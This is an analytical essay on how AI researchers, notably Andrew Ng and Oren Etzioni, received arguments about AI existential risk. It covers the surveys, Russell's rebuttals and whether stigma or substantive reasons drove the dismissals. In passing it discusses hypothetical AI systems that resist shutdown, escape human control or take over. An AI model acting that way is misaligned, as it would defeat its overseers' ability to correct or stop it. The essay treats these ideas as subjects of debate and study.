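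Ng was harsher in an answer on Quora, which HuffPost republished as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*. This time he described the worry as being about "AI evil superintelligence", and added that people had not even landed on Mars yet. He saw no realistic path to AI threatening humanity, and he thought fears of killer AI were already leading policymakers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom". In January 2017 he told The Ringer, in *Talking AI Disruption With the Man Who Built Google's Brain*, that he was glad the interviewer had asked about jobs, which he called a real issue, instead of killer robots "or Terminator or whatever".

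By then other people were using Ng's remark in arguments about lethal autonomous weapons. In 2017, 116 technology leaders asked the United Nations to ban these weapons. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) reported their letter and then offered Ng as an example of someone less concerned, with a version of the quotation that ends "we'll have plenty of time to figure it out". But weapons that select their own targets do not require superintelligence, or any technology that is centuries away. Because "killer robots" can refer to either subject, readers could easily mistake Ng's view of superintelligence for his view of autonomous weapons.

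### What the comparison claims, and Russell's replies

The Mars comparison combines claims about timing, what researchers can usefully do, and priorities. Stuart Russell, Norvig's co-author and a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered it in an October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He argued that a distant danger can still call for immediate work. If astronomers found a large asteroid that was going to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution. When to begin depends on how long the preparation will take as well as on when the danger arrives. If the danger is fifty years away and a solution takes forty, people have ten years to start, and they should start sooner if they don't know how long a solution takes.

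Russell's asteroid analogy works as a reply only if Ng's estimate is unreliable. The asteroid is certain to arrive in fifty years, whereas Ng was talking about hundreds or thousands of years and doubted that anyone was on a path to dangerous AI at all. If Ng was right about the time, even a very slow research programme could wait.

Andrew Ng forecast that the danger from AI was centuries away, but in an interview in the spring of 2015 he said he didn't know what would happen even five years ahead. His main argument at a NIPS symposium was that longer forecasts are useless because the best forecasters can't predict anything more than five years away. Murray Shanahan, one of the symposium's organisers, replied that someone who is completely uncertain about everything after five years can't rule out general AI in twenty. Ng could not consistently dismiss all long-range forecasts and also rely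 on his own, though he could still have said that nobody had given him a good reason to expect general AI in twenty years.

The claim that nobody could do useful work on the problem was more defensible. Ng expected human-level AI to need ideas that nobody had come up with yet, and it is hard to make a machine safe without knowing how it works. Russell called the Mars analogy false because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments already spend enormous sums on making AI more capable. He preferred to compare AI development to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. His comparison gives a reason to think about the problem, but it does not show that doing so would produce useful work.

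Russell's better answer is that he had a specific problem to work on, the incomplete goals that designers give AI systems. He wanted researchers to stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective, and they could start without knowing which algorithms would eventually reach human level. Shane Legg of DeepMind had also given the NIPS symposium a list of research topics, including keeping a system's goals stable, making sure people can interrupt it, and testing it in a closed environment. Legg thought the media made the risks sound more imminent than they were, but that the research problems still deserved more thought and money. In 2015 nobody could know whether solutions would work on much more capable systems. Ng thought someone should be doing such research, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that it wasn't productive, unless he meant it wouldn't be productive for him.

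Russell had less to say about Ng's claim that present harms matter more. He pointed to social-media algorithms, which were designed to maximise clicks and had learned to change what users wanted, as an existing example of machines pursuing the wrong objective. If he was right, research on objectives could reduce both present and future harms, so people would not always have to choose which to address. However, this does not help with Ng's favourite example, self-driving trucks, which put drivers out of work even when they do exactly what their designers intended.

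Ng did not say which policymakers had misallocated resources, or how much. Other researchers had some reason to worry about their budgets. Conitzer (2016), in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a call at a large American science meeting to spend 10% of the AI research budget on studying AI's effects on society, when money was already tight. But that proposal covered societal effects in general, which would include the job losses that Ng wanted people to discuss.

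Bostrom and Russell argued that a capable system with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous. Ng's remarks about sentience and evil do not address this argument, because the machine in it, like Omohundro's chess robot, needs no feelings to resist shutdown. Someone can accept everything Ng said about the difference between intelligence and sentience and still believe such a system would be dangerous.

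### Etzioni asks for data

Etzioni had argued against fears of dangerous AI since at least December 2014, when he published an article claiming in its title that AI would empower people, not exterminate them. The article distinguished intelligence from autonomy. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, reports that Etzioni later called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". A reader of SeekingEternity's LessWrong thread *Etzioni* noted that he had already co-written a widely read paper on long-term AI safety in 1994, though it was not about superintelligence.

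In February 2016 Bostrom spoke at AAAI's annual conference in Phoenix, mostly to computer scientists. Conitzer, an AI researcher at Duke University who was there, thought he was the most controversial speaker at the conference in recent memory. In a panel afterward, Etzioni said the talk had been blissfully devoid of any data, and the audience laughed in support. He quickly acknowledged that the lack of data was inherent in the problem. Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president, doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen and asked what experiments could test the idea. Moshe Vardi of Rice University said it was as though people had responded to the discovery of DNA's structure by immediately discussing all the ways to abuse it.

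The following month Etzioni collected his own data by asking AAAI to send an anonymous one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, whom it elects for significant and sustained contributions to AI. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows answered, a response rate of 41%. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the share of respondents who chose each of the four answers, and multiplying each share by 80 gives the number of fellows.

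| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016, under a headline that said experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He added the last two rows together and counted 74 of the 80 fellows, or 92.5%, as placing superintelligence beyond what he called the foreseeable horizon.

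The first three rows add up to 60 of the 80 fellows, or 75%, who expected people to build superintelligence eventually. This total and Etzioni's are both correct, and both include the 54 fellows who chose "more than 25 years." Etzioni grouped these 54 with the fellows who thought superintelligence would never happen, although the two groups disagree about whether it will.

The answer "more than 25 years" also covers very different opinions. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have chosen it, and so would the fellow who commented that it would most likely take centuries, "But not never" (reprinted in BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence*). Only the second agrees with Ng, but the survey could not distinguish them. Respondents could not give a probability either, so a researcher who saw a one-in-five chance of superintelligence by 2040 would probably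 still have chosen "more than 25 years" as a best guess.

### Whom Bostrom had asked

Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main source of data on when human-level AI would arrive was a set of opinion surveys, and he presented the AAAI fellows as the people who should really know. He was referring to a questionnaire that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They asked respondents when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do the work of most professions no worse than a typical person. They also asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last column of the table adds together the average shares for the two bad outcomes.

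| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% |

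The sample leans towards people with a special interest in the subject. The 72 people from the general AI meetings made up 42% of the respondents, and the 29 most-cited authors made up only 17%. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, so people there knew who was asking, and they replied at much higher rates. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the first of these conferences, refused to answer, saying that even formulating such a questionnaire was biased and a waste of time.

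Müller and Bostrom tried to find out whether people like Dreyfus had skewed the result by not responding. They wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 of the most-cited authors, and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the missing respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to show much.

The most-cited authors were the respondents most like Etzioni's fellows, so their answers are the best check on his complaint. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was ten years later than the overall median, but their median date for a 90% chance was 2070, five years earlier. The groups differed more on what would happen next. The most-cited authors saw a 50% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of reaching the human level, while the general AI researchers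 put it at 90%. The most-cited authors were also less worried, giving good outcomes a combined 60% chance and an existential catastrophe 8%, a third of the general AI researchers' figure. Etzioni was right that Bostrom's overall averages made AI experts look more worried than the field's most-cited authors were, though 8% is not a small chance of existential catastrophe.

### The reply from Dafoe and Russell

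Russell was one of the fellows who answered Etzioni's survey, and he had chosen "more than 25 years". He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Their main objection was that Etzioni had never asked about danger. He had asked the fellows when superintelligence would arrive, and concluded from their answers that experts did not consider it a threat. Bostrom had asked about its effect on humanity, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied saw at least a 15% chance that the effect would be bad or extremely bad.

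Etzioni's headline follows from the fellows' answers only if nothing more than 25 years away can be a threat. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Russell expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years and still thought it dangerous, so the assumption was false of at least one person surveyed. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, repeated the mistake when it reported Etzioni's figures as what experts think of "malign superintelligence" and summed up the answer as "Not much".

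Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed. More than half of Bostrom's respondents had put a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away, so his results suggested that most fellows would choose a date at least as distant for superintelligence. The most-cited authors' answers suggested the same, since a researcher who expected an even chance of human-level machines by 2050, and then an even chance of superintelligence within another thirty years, would have chosen "more than 25 years" in 2016. Bostrom thought the dates in his survey were, if anything, too early, and he wrote in his book that its argument does not depend on a breakthrough being close.

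Dafoe and Russell overstated one point when they wrote that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. Etzioni asked fellows when people would achieve superintelligence, so one who thought it likely but far from certain had no better answer than "more than 25 years".

Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell had a good answer to Etzioni's complaint that pessimists often forget AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. They replied that engineers who study nuclear meltdowns have not forgotten that electricity is useful. In his 2019 article, Russell added that the benefits depend on managing the risks. After Chernobyl, the world added new nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the earlier rate. He also rejected Etzioni's comparison of Musk and Hawking to the weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms because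 they feared a technology they did not understand. Russell wrote that, whatever one thinks of Musk or Hawking, it would be hard to call Alan Turing, I. J. Good or Marvin Minsky unqualified to discuss AI.

Dafoe and Russell also accused Etzioni of an ad hominem attack on Bostrom. Etzioni had quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who called Bostrom a professional scaremonger, said that the role of Bostrom's institute was to find existential threats, and continued, "I am tempted to refer to him as the 'Donald Trump' of AI." In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni said that he should not have quoted the comparison and had not meant to endorse it. He had apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted.

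The rest of Etzioni's response was friendly and brief. He said they all wanted scientists to assess the risk with data and all thought the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, but he did not answer the objection that his data were about something else. That year he also told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about over fifty or a hundred years, but was neither urgent nor imminent. Bostrom had never said it was imminent. The two men therefore disagreed less about when superintelligence might arrive than about whether people should start preparing for it, and Etzioni had not asked about that in his survey.

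### Whom the two men named

One might expect Ng and Etzioni to mention the singularitarian and rationalist origins of concern about AI risk if those origins were why they rejected it. In the interviews and talks described above, Ng talks about killer robots, evil AI, the *Terminator* films and superintelligence, but does not mention LessWrong, Kurzweil or the Singularity Institute. The worried people named in the Fusion article are Musk and Hawking. Etzioni brought up Frankenstein, Musk, Hawking and the weavers. The parts of his September article that Dafoe and Russell, AI Impacts and BioEdge quoted or summarised are about Bostrom and his institute, and do not mention LessWrong, Kurzweil or the Singularity Institute either.

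Anyone who wanted to use AI risk concern's ties to transhumanism against it could easily have targeted Bostrom. He had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and the Singularity Institute later sponsored its annual meetings. The anonymous fellow did discount Bostrom's views because of who he was, but the complaint was that Bostrom's job was to find threats. That complaint has nothing to do with immortality or science fiction, and a critic could make it about a climate scientist or a bank regulator.

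Ng and Etzioni may still have had the older circles in mind. Both had sat on the AAAI panel whose report named Kurzweil, so they knew something of the idea's history. People also don't usually say that they are avoiding an idea because it is embarrassing. After the Phoenix talk, Conitzer saw people complain on social media that giving Bostrom such a platform lent him credibility he did not deserve. That is a concern about standing, but it could come from disliking the people he associated with or from thinking that his arguments were bad.

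Bostrom's questionnaire is better evidence that the association mattered. He and Müller deliberately avoided the words "singularity", "artificial general intelligence" and even "artificial intelligence", because these would have linked the questionnaire to certain groups or opinions. They expected some researchers to react to the words before considering the question. Dafoe and Russell may have been similarly careful. To show that serious people shared the concern, they listed Turing, Norbert Wiener, Good and Minsky, and did not mention Yudkowsky or his institute. They might have been avoiding an embarrassing connection, or simply choosing the names that would most impress computer scientists.

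LessWrong readers paid close attention to both men. They discussed the Fusion interview in a thread called *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI). In the thread about Etzioni's 2014 article, one reader suggested that Etzioni meant something different by "intelligence". Another thought his view must come from "motivated cognition", since no smart person could reach his conclusion without an enormous blind spot. Much like the person who called Bostrom a scaremonger, this reader explained an opponent's opinion as a personal failing.

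Ng's and Etzioni's public remarks give little support to the idea that they were reacting to rationalists or singularitarians in particular. Ng had a technical reason, the narrowness of supervised learning, and he repeated it to different audiences. Both men did associate the concern with science fiction. This seems to have affected which argument they answered, since they spent much effort denying that machines would become sentient or evil, which Bostrom and Russell had not claimed. They could have picked up the association from newspapers as easily as from the Singularity Summits. Conitzer wrote that AI researchers were frustrated to see every other article about their field illustrated with a picture from *The Terminator*.

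### Their later positions

In 2020 Etzioni published a list of warning signs that advanced AI was getting close. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises them: programs that can formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test. He thought the full Turing test would come too late to serve as a warning. The list was an improvement on his survey because in it he specified what would count as evidence that he should worry. The post's writer replied that developers would have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before they could deploy self-driving cars and AI doctors, though whether those solutions would work for general AI was a separate debate.

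Some of these signs have since appeared, at least in part. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, and language models can solve the short pronoun puzzles that Etzioni suggested as a limited Turing test. He remained unconvinced in 2023, when he told the *New York Times* that "hypothetical" was a polite word for what he thought of talk about existential risk.

Ng has not changed his mind either. He publicly opposed the pause in training the most powerful AI systems that an open letter called for in March 2023. Montgomery wondered whether Ng had not signed the letter because he was embarrassed by his Mars prediction, but a simpler explanation is that he still disagreed. In February 2025 he wrote in his newsletter, *The Batch*, that he would rather talk about "responsible AI" than "AI safety", because whether AI causes harm depends on how people apply it. Unlike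 the Mars comparison, this argument does not rely on dangerous AI being centuries away, but it does assume that people will remain in control of how AI is used, which Bostrom and Russell dispute.

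## The case that stigma drove the rejection

People who hold the social explanation think stigma works mostly by keeping a subject out of serious conversation. They would not expect Ng or Etzioni to have mentioned LessWrong in an interview, so they look at what researchers told each other and at who kept quiet. Their most detailed account comes from David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who went into AI largely because he feared it could cause human extinction.

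Krueger (2023) had assumed that AI researchers had good reasons for not worrying about AI risk, but after ten years among them concluded in *Facing ai extinction* that their main reasons were "cultural and historical". Several waves of hype had come to nothing by 2012, so most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they reproduced human intelligence and had turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers often did not know the arguments themselves.

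The social explanation relies heavily on that last observation. A researcher who rejects an argument on technical grounds should be able to say what is wrong with it, and someone who has never looked at it can't. But people also ignore arguments without examining them because the subject seems remote. In 2010, an engineer struggling to make a program recognise faces could decide that superintelligence was not an urgent concern without reading Omohundro. To show that stigma played a part, Krueger and others need evidence that researchers were put off by the people associated with the idea or by the harm they would suffer for agreeing with it.

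### Bengio's laboratory

In 2013 Krueger began a master's degree in the Montreal laboratory of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. He expected to find that the experts either had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not really thought about it. A few did look forward to it, but most had not thought about it.

Over drinks, one of Krueger's labmates asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth" and that what came next was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He tried to explain that such an AI would want to colonise the universe and would find better uses for the matter in the Earth, but that did not help. His colleagues were clearly not used to the subject, but they could have found his answer strange without ever having heard of LessWrong.

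The argument spread through the laboratory after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Krueger recalls Bengio saying that the concern came from people who "read too much science fiction". Bengio played down the concern on Radio Canada, then posted the broadcast to the laboratory's mailing list with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's first open letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread drew 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger says that when he first began arguing with AI researchers about the danger, virtually everyone "openly mocked" him or called him crazy.

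The emails are better evidence than the remembered mockery because Krueger can still count and quote them, but they support his case less. The 66 replies show that people were willing to discuss the subject, and Bengio answered a master's student 11 times. His arguments were not always good. The one Krueger remembers best, made in person, was that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent, which only rebuts the view that brain size alone is enough. But Bengio soon came to think that the concern was valid and that a few people should probably work on it, though he thought other problems were more pressing.

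In his first email, Krueger also recommended Kruel's interviews with AI researchers, with a link to them on LessWrong's wiki. He doesn't mention anyone objecting to the link. If the site's reputation had been enough to discredit the argument in Montreal, someone could easily have said so.

### The company the idea kept

Scientists don't have time to examine every alarming claim, so even those who bear no malice judge claims roughly by who makes them. A claim made alongside promises of immortality therefore starts at a disadvantage.

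In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Toby Walsh (2016), an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, suggested that people outside mainstream AI had debated the singularity more than those inside, perhaps partly because many of its proponents were outsiders. He gave no examples. He added that people had come to connect the idea with "somewhat challenging ideas like life extension and transhumanism", and he thought this had distracted them from an important question. Walsh doubted the singularity himself, so he had no reason to make excuses for its reception. However, he was writing about runaway growth in machine intelligence, rather than about whether such machines would be dangerous.

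In *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, Eden (2016) explained how the association could do damage. People used "singularity" both for a future in which machines threaten human existence and for one in which humans merge with technology and overcome disease and ageing. Anyone who confused the two could dismiss warnings about the first as more promises of the second. Eden complained that critics called the whole debate "cultish" and "Rapture of the Nerds" nonsense instead of addressing it. He had a stake in the debate's reputation because he had organised conference sessions on the singularity at which Singularity Institute researchers spoke.

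Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote on his website that he had taken the singularity seriously since 2006, partly because of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which he found "sensational but on the whole extremely compelling". He prefaced this by admitting that he might be "going out on a limb" among proper scientists, and added that he hoped he was one of them. Davison evidently expected some colleagues to think less of him for agreeing with Kurzweil, but he published the remark anyway.

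An anonymous commenter on *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, a post by Rob Bensinger of MIRI on the rationalist forum LessWrong, described having worked at a large technology company's AI laboratory where it was a faux pas to bring up the dangers of general AI, even over lunch. Colleagues found the subject distracting, and rude because it implied that their own work was harmful. Raising it was also low-status, which the commenter illustrated by imagining a colleague who replies, "Wait, are you one of those LessWrong people?" The imagined colleague then assumes that the speaker is "anti-woke" and disapproves of Google's firing of James Damore, an engineer who had written a memo about women in technology.

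Google fired Damore in 2017, so this attitude came too late to explain how researchers received the idea before 2014. It also concerns politics rather than immortality, though a community's bad reputation can last while the reasons for it change.

Samuel Bowman, who studies language models at New York University, expected a similar reaction when he set up a research group on AI alignment there in 2022. His announcement answered an imaginary reader who suspected that he was really talking about "Those Weird Rationalists", Peter Thiel or colonising Mars, presumably because he thought colleagues would ask. Bowman replied that a confusing mess of communities had some claim on the field's history, but that its basic premise was worth taking seriously regardless. Elsewhere he gave a simpler explanation, writing that "clumsy, arrogant presentations" of the argument increasingly turned academics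 off. That complaint is about how people presented the argument rather than their ties to a particular subculture.

### Fear for one's career

Krueger made his strongest claim in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He said that for most of his time in the field, extinction from AI was "a taboo topic", and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. He thought this had delayed the public conversation by years. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, recorded a similar fear in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). One of the objections he collected is that important AI researchers might get angry and retaliate.

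Neither man names anyone who lost a job or a grant in this way. Krueger argued with his own supervisor in front of the whole laboratory, and later became an assistant professor at Cambridge and then a professor in Montreal. His career is weak evidence that a researcher could speak openly and prosper, because people who left the field or kept quiet are less likely to write memoirs about it. Fear can also keep people quiet even if they are in no real danger.

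By 2016 Krueger was meeting more politeness than mockery. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would answer "That's cool" and say they worked on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a cult member and changing the subject to avoid his beliefs, but he admits he still doesn't know what was going on. Researchers who thought his work was speculative but harmless would have behaved much the same way.

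### Private worry and public silence

If worried researchers keep quiet, their colleagues will underestimate how common the worry is. Suppose thirty people in a department of a hundred are worried, but each will say so only after hearing five others do so. Then nobody speaks, and all hundred conclude that the worry is rare. Bensinger thought something like this was happening in machine learning. He argued that when a researcher became concerned, the news did not spread because the researcher did not want to sound like a weird outsider or seem to be attacking the field.

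Stuart Russell wrote that he had met senior researchers who had never shown concern in public but were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger in the rationalist community, quoted the remark in Alexander (2015), *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. Russell did not say who the researchers were or how many he had met, and they may have exaggerated their agreement when talking to a colleague who cared so much about the issue.

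His report fits the results of Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the most-cited AI authors gave an average 8% chance of existential catastrophe. Few researchers of their standing were saying anything like that in public in 2013. But most of the authors in that group did not reply, and a few very worried people could have produced much of the average.

Another example is the 2009 AAAI panel, whose group on pace and control wanted scientists to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. As Alexander recounts, the group's chair, the Chicago professor David McAllester, told a newspaper that machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves, and that this would be an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Nobody could have guessed his view from the panel's report. But he also discussed the problem of friendly AI on his blog, so he was not hiding it. His concern was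 left out of the report because the report summarised the majority view, which could happen without anyone being afraid to speak.

### Who counts as an expert

A profession can also defend itself by deciding whose opinion counts. Alexander argued that critics of AI risk kept changing whose opinion they would accept. When he became interested in AI risk around 2007, he wrote, most people told him to come back when someone other than "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. Then Gates, Hawking, Musk and hundreds of other academics and businesspeople said they were concerned, and the critics replied that no real experts in the field agreed with them.

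His examples of the second reply were three recent articles, including the Fusion interview with Ng, that contrasted worried celebrities with AI researchers who knew better. He complained that the articles relied on the same few sceptics, and answered with a list of ten contemporary researchers, plus Turing and Good. He chose people who were prominent in AI and had made several strong statements about a near-term singularity or an extreme risk from superintelligence. Besides Russell, McAllester and Davison, the list included Shane Legg of DeepMind, Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. Sutton had told a conference that human-level AIs "will not be under our control".

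The list refutes the claim that no real expert was concerned. It can't show how common concern was, because Alexander looked for people who agreed and did not count the rest. His criteria also covered people who expected a singularity without fearing it. One of the ten, Hans Moravec, welcomed the prospect of robots succeeding humanity.

The complaint about shifting demands is harder to assess. Alexander did not say who told him in 2007 to come back with someone better than crackpots, so they may not be the same people who later asked for experts. Asking for experts is also reasonable on a technical question. Journalists and bloggers wrote the three articles, so the articles are poor evidence of how AI researchers decided whom to believe.

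One of Alexander's readers gave another reason to discount the list, arguing that people who expect great things from AI are more likely to become AI researchers, just as people who hope to find life on Mars are more likely to look for it. Alexander replied that critics could not call worried researchers biased and worried outsiders ignorant, because that would leave nobody to trust. Another reader answered that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. Both readers have a point, but a critic who reasons this way must also discount sceptical researchers for their biases.

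Yampolskiy defined expertise in a way that favored his own side. He wrote that most AI experts are not experts on AI safety, and compared them to people who know all about cement but not where to put the emergency exits. His definition leaves only the people who chose to work on safety, and nearly all of them were worried before they started.

### The insults

Yampolskiy also collected about three dozen insulting descriptions of the concern and the people who hold it, including "crypto-religious", "pseudoscientific", "mental masturbation", "AI weenies" and "nerd Apocalypse". On a first reading, they look like strong evidence that critics despised a subculture.

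A quarter of these phrases, including the last two, come from a single source, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. Yampolskiy himself gives web developers as an example of people who comment on AI safety without expertise. Cegłowski is not an AI researcher, so his contempt, though real, is little evidence of why AI researchers rejected the argument. Critics used at least six of the other phrases, such as "luddite", "technophobic" and "technopanic", to accuse worried people of fearing technology. Those words don't fit transhumanists, who hoped that technology would save them from death. Critics who used them probably had someone else in mind, or had not looked closely at the people they were insulting.

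Yampolskiy sorted about 35 objections to concern about AI risk into categories and put only six under "biased". Most of the others are claims about technology, priorities or ethics, such as that superintelligence is impossible or that people could turn a dangerous machine off. People can give a respectable reason for a view they hold out of embarrassment, so his categories can't establish why the critics objected. But he compared these critics to people who deny climate change and had little wish to flatter them, and he still classed few of their objections as biased.

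### What the witnesses had at stake

Most of the people who describe the stigma want others to share their concern. Krueger (2026) wrote *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* as the founding chief executive of Evitable, a non-profit that works on the risks of AI. Alexander thanked people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute for help with his essay. Advocates have a reason to prefer the social explanation, because if researchers rejected the argument out of snobbery, its advocates don't have to ask whether they made it badly. Walsh had no such reason, and his statement is the most cautious.

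Alexander's essay also contains evidence against a strong version of the stigma story. He concluded that sceptics and believers hardly disagreed, since both thought a few bright people should start on the problem and nobody should panic or ban AI research. He quoted LeCun, perhaps the most vocal sceptic, as saying that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and far off, "we still need to think about it". LeCun was willing to consider the subject but disagreed about how urgent it was.

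### Other social reasons for the rejection

Researchers could also have rejected the argument for social reasons that had little to do with singularitarians. The specific dismissals Krueger recalls were mostly complaints about science fiction or philosophy.

Science fiction overlaps with the singularitarian association, because Vinge wrote novels that many of his admirers read. But *The Terminator* came out in 1984, long before the Singularity Institute was founded, and would have embarrassed AI researchers even if the institute had never existed. Yampolskiy thought that sensational news coverage had given many AI researchers "Terminator-aversion", so that they connected every mention of AI risk with Hollywood. People also kept making the comparison after the warning no longer came mainly from singularitarians. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by AI researchers responding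 to a 2023 statement that many leading scientists had signed, opens by calling extinction by superintelligent AI a "well-known Hollywood plotline".

Celebrities caused a different kind of irritation. Krueger says that the media's discussion of Bostrom's book annoyed virtually all AI researchers, who saw it as ignorant speculation. Scientists in any field might resent a rich or famous outsider who tells the public that their work could end the world. The publicity may have helped the argument as well as hurt it. Krueger thinks researchers engaged with the subject only once they felt they had to defend themselves in public.

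Krueger also remembers people dismissing *Superintelligence* as "philosophy", as if that were enough to refute it. He doesn't mention any of them bringing up Bostrom's transhumanism. They may have been objecting to how Bostrom argued, from first principles about machines that nobody could test, which would make their complaint partly substantive. Deep-learning researchers also dismissed Russell, who was not a philosopher, as belonging to an older school of AI.

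Researchers wanted their field to succeed, which would have given them a reason to resist the warning whoever gave it. Deep learning had been unfashionable for years and was just starting to succeed, and Krueger thinks that worrying about its success would have "rained on their parade". Yampolskiy reports that a paper on malevolent AI prompted some senior researchers to get in touch with concerns about what it might do to the field's development and funding. LeCun had written in 2013 that hype "killed AI four times in the last five decades". A researcher who feared another AI winter had reason to discourage talk of superhuman machines, whether the speaker was promising immortality or predicting extinction. Bensinger, who shared Krueger's concern, thought money was only a small part of the explanation, because researchers could say much more about the danger without coming close to having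 to quit.

One way to separate these causes is to see whether people find the warning more persuasive when it comes from colleagues they respect. Those who rejected it because of the people associated with it should, while those who were protecting the field or unconvinced by the argument might not. After the 2023 statement, Andrew Ng wrote in his newsletter that the signatories included AI scientists he really respected, but he remained unconvinced and titled his reply "Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!"

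## The case that researchers had substantive reasons

Ng reacted to the 2023 statement as one would expect if his objections were technical. According to the substantive explanation, most AI researchers in 2015 were like him. They built AI programs for a living, saw every day how easily the programs failed, and could find serious gaps in the argument for AI risk regardless of who made it.

### An eighth-grade science test

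Etzioni had the most concrete evidence that AI was still weak. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) excerpts his article from that December, in which he wrote that programs could not pass fourth-grade science tests. The next year his institute offered $50,000 for the best program for answering eighth-grade science questions.

*Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) describes a four-month contest that 780 teams entered and in which 170 submitted a final program. The organisers hid 2,583 real questions among more than 18,000 fake ones to stop teams from cheating by answering them by hand. Every question had four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. A simple search of Wikipedia scored 40.7%. The best program scored 59.31%, and the second and third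 were about one point behind.

The winner, Chaim Linhart, had his program search textbooks, study guides and Wikipedia for text that matched the question and each answer. He estimated that searching alone would score as much as 55%. The rest of its score came from clues such as the length of the answers or the presence of "none of the above". This method fails when no text states the answer in similar words. All three winning programs missed a question about what scientists can learn from earthquakes about the planet's history. The right answer was that the continents are always moving, but another option was the true but irrelevant statement that dinosaurs became extinct about 65 million years ago.

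The month after the contest closed, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Etzioni was not alarmed. In the Scientific American interview *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, he called such programs "narrow savants" and said that AlphaGo had learned from 30 million positions, whereas a student can't prepare for an exam by studying 30 million earlier exams. For a researcher wondering whether machines would soon outwit people, the contest was better evidence than any essay on superintelligence, because hundreds of teams had attempted something a child can do and none had come close to doing it well.

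However, the contest measured what programs could do in 2016, not how fast they were improving. In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019), Clark, Etzioni and colleagues reported that the institute's own program, Aristo, had scored 91.6% on eighth-grade questions and more than 83% on twelfth-grade questions. These were multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up only about a quarter of New York's eighth-grade exam, and they differed from the contest's questions. Even so, this was a very large improvement in under four years.

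Most of the improvement came from language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. The 2016 winners had thought a score of 80% would take deeper reasoning about science. Clark and colleagues found signs that Aristo did some reasoning, but thought it was still far from how people solve problems. When they increased the answer choices per question from four to eight, adding wrong answers chosen to fool the program, its scores fell by about 10%.

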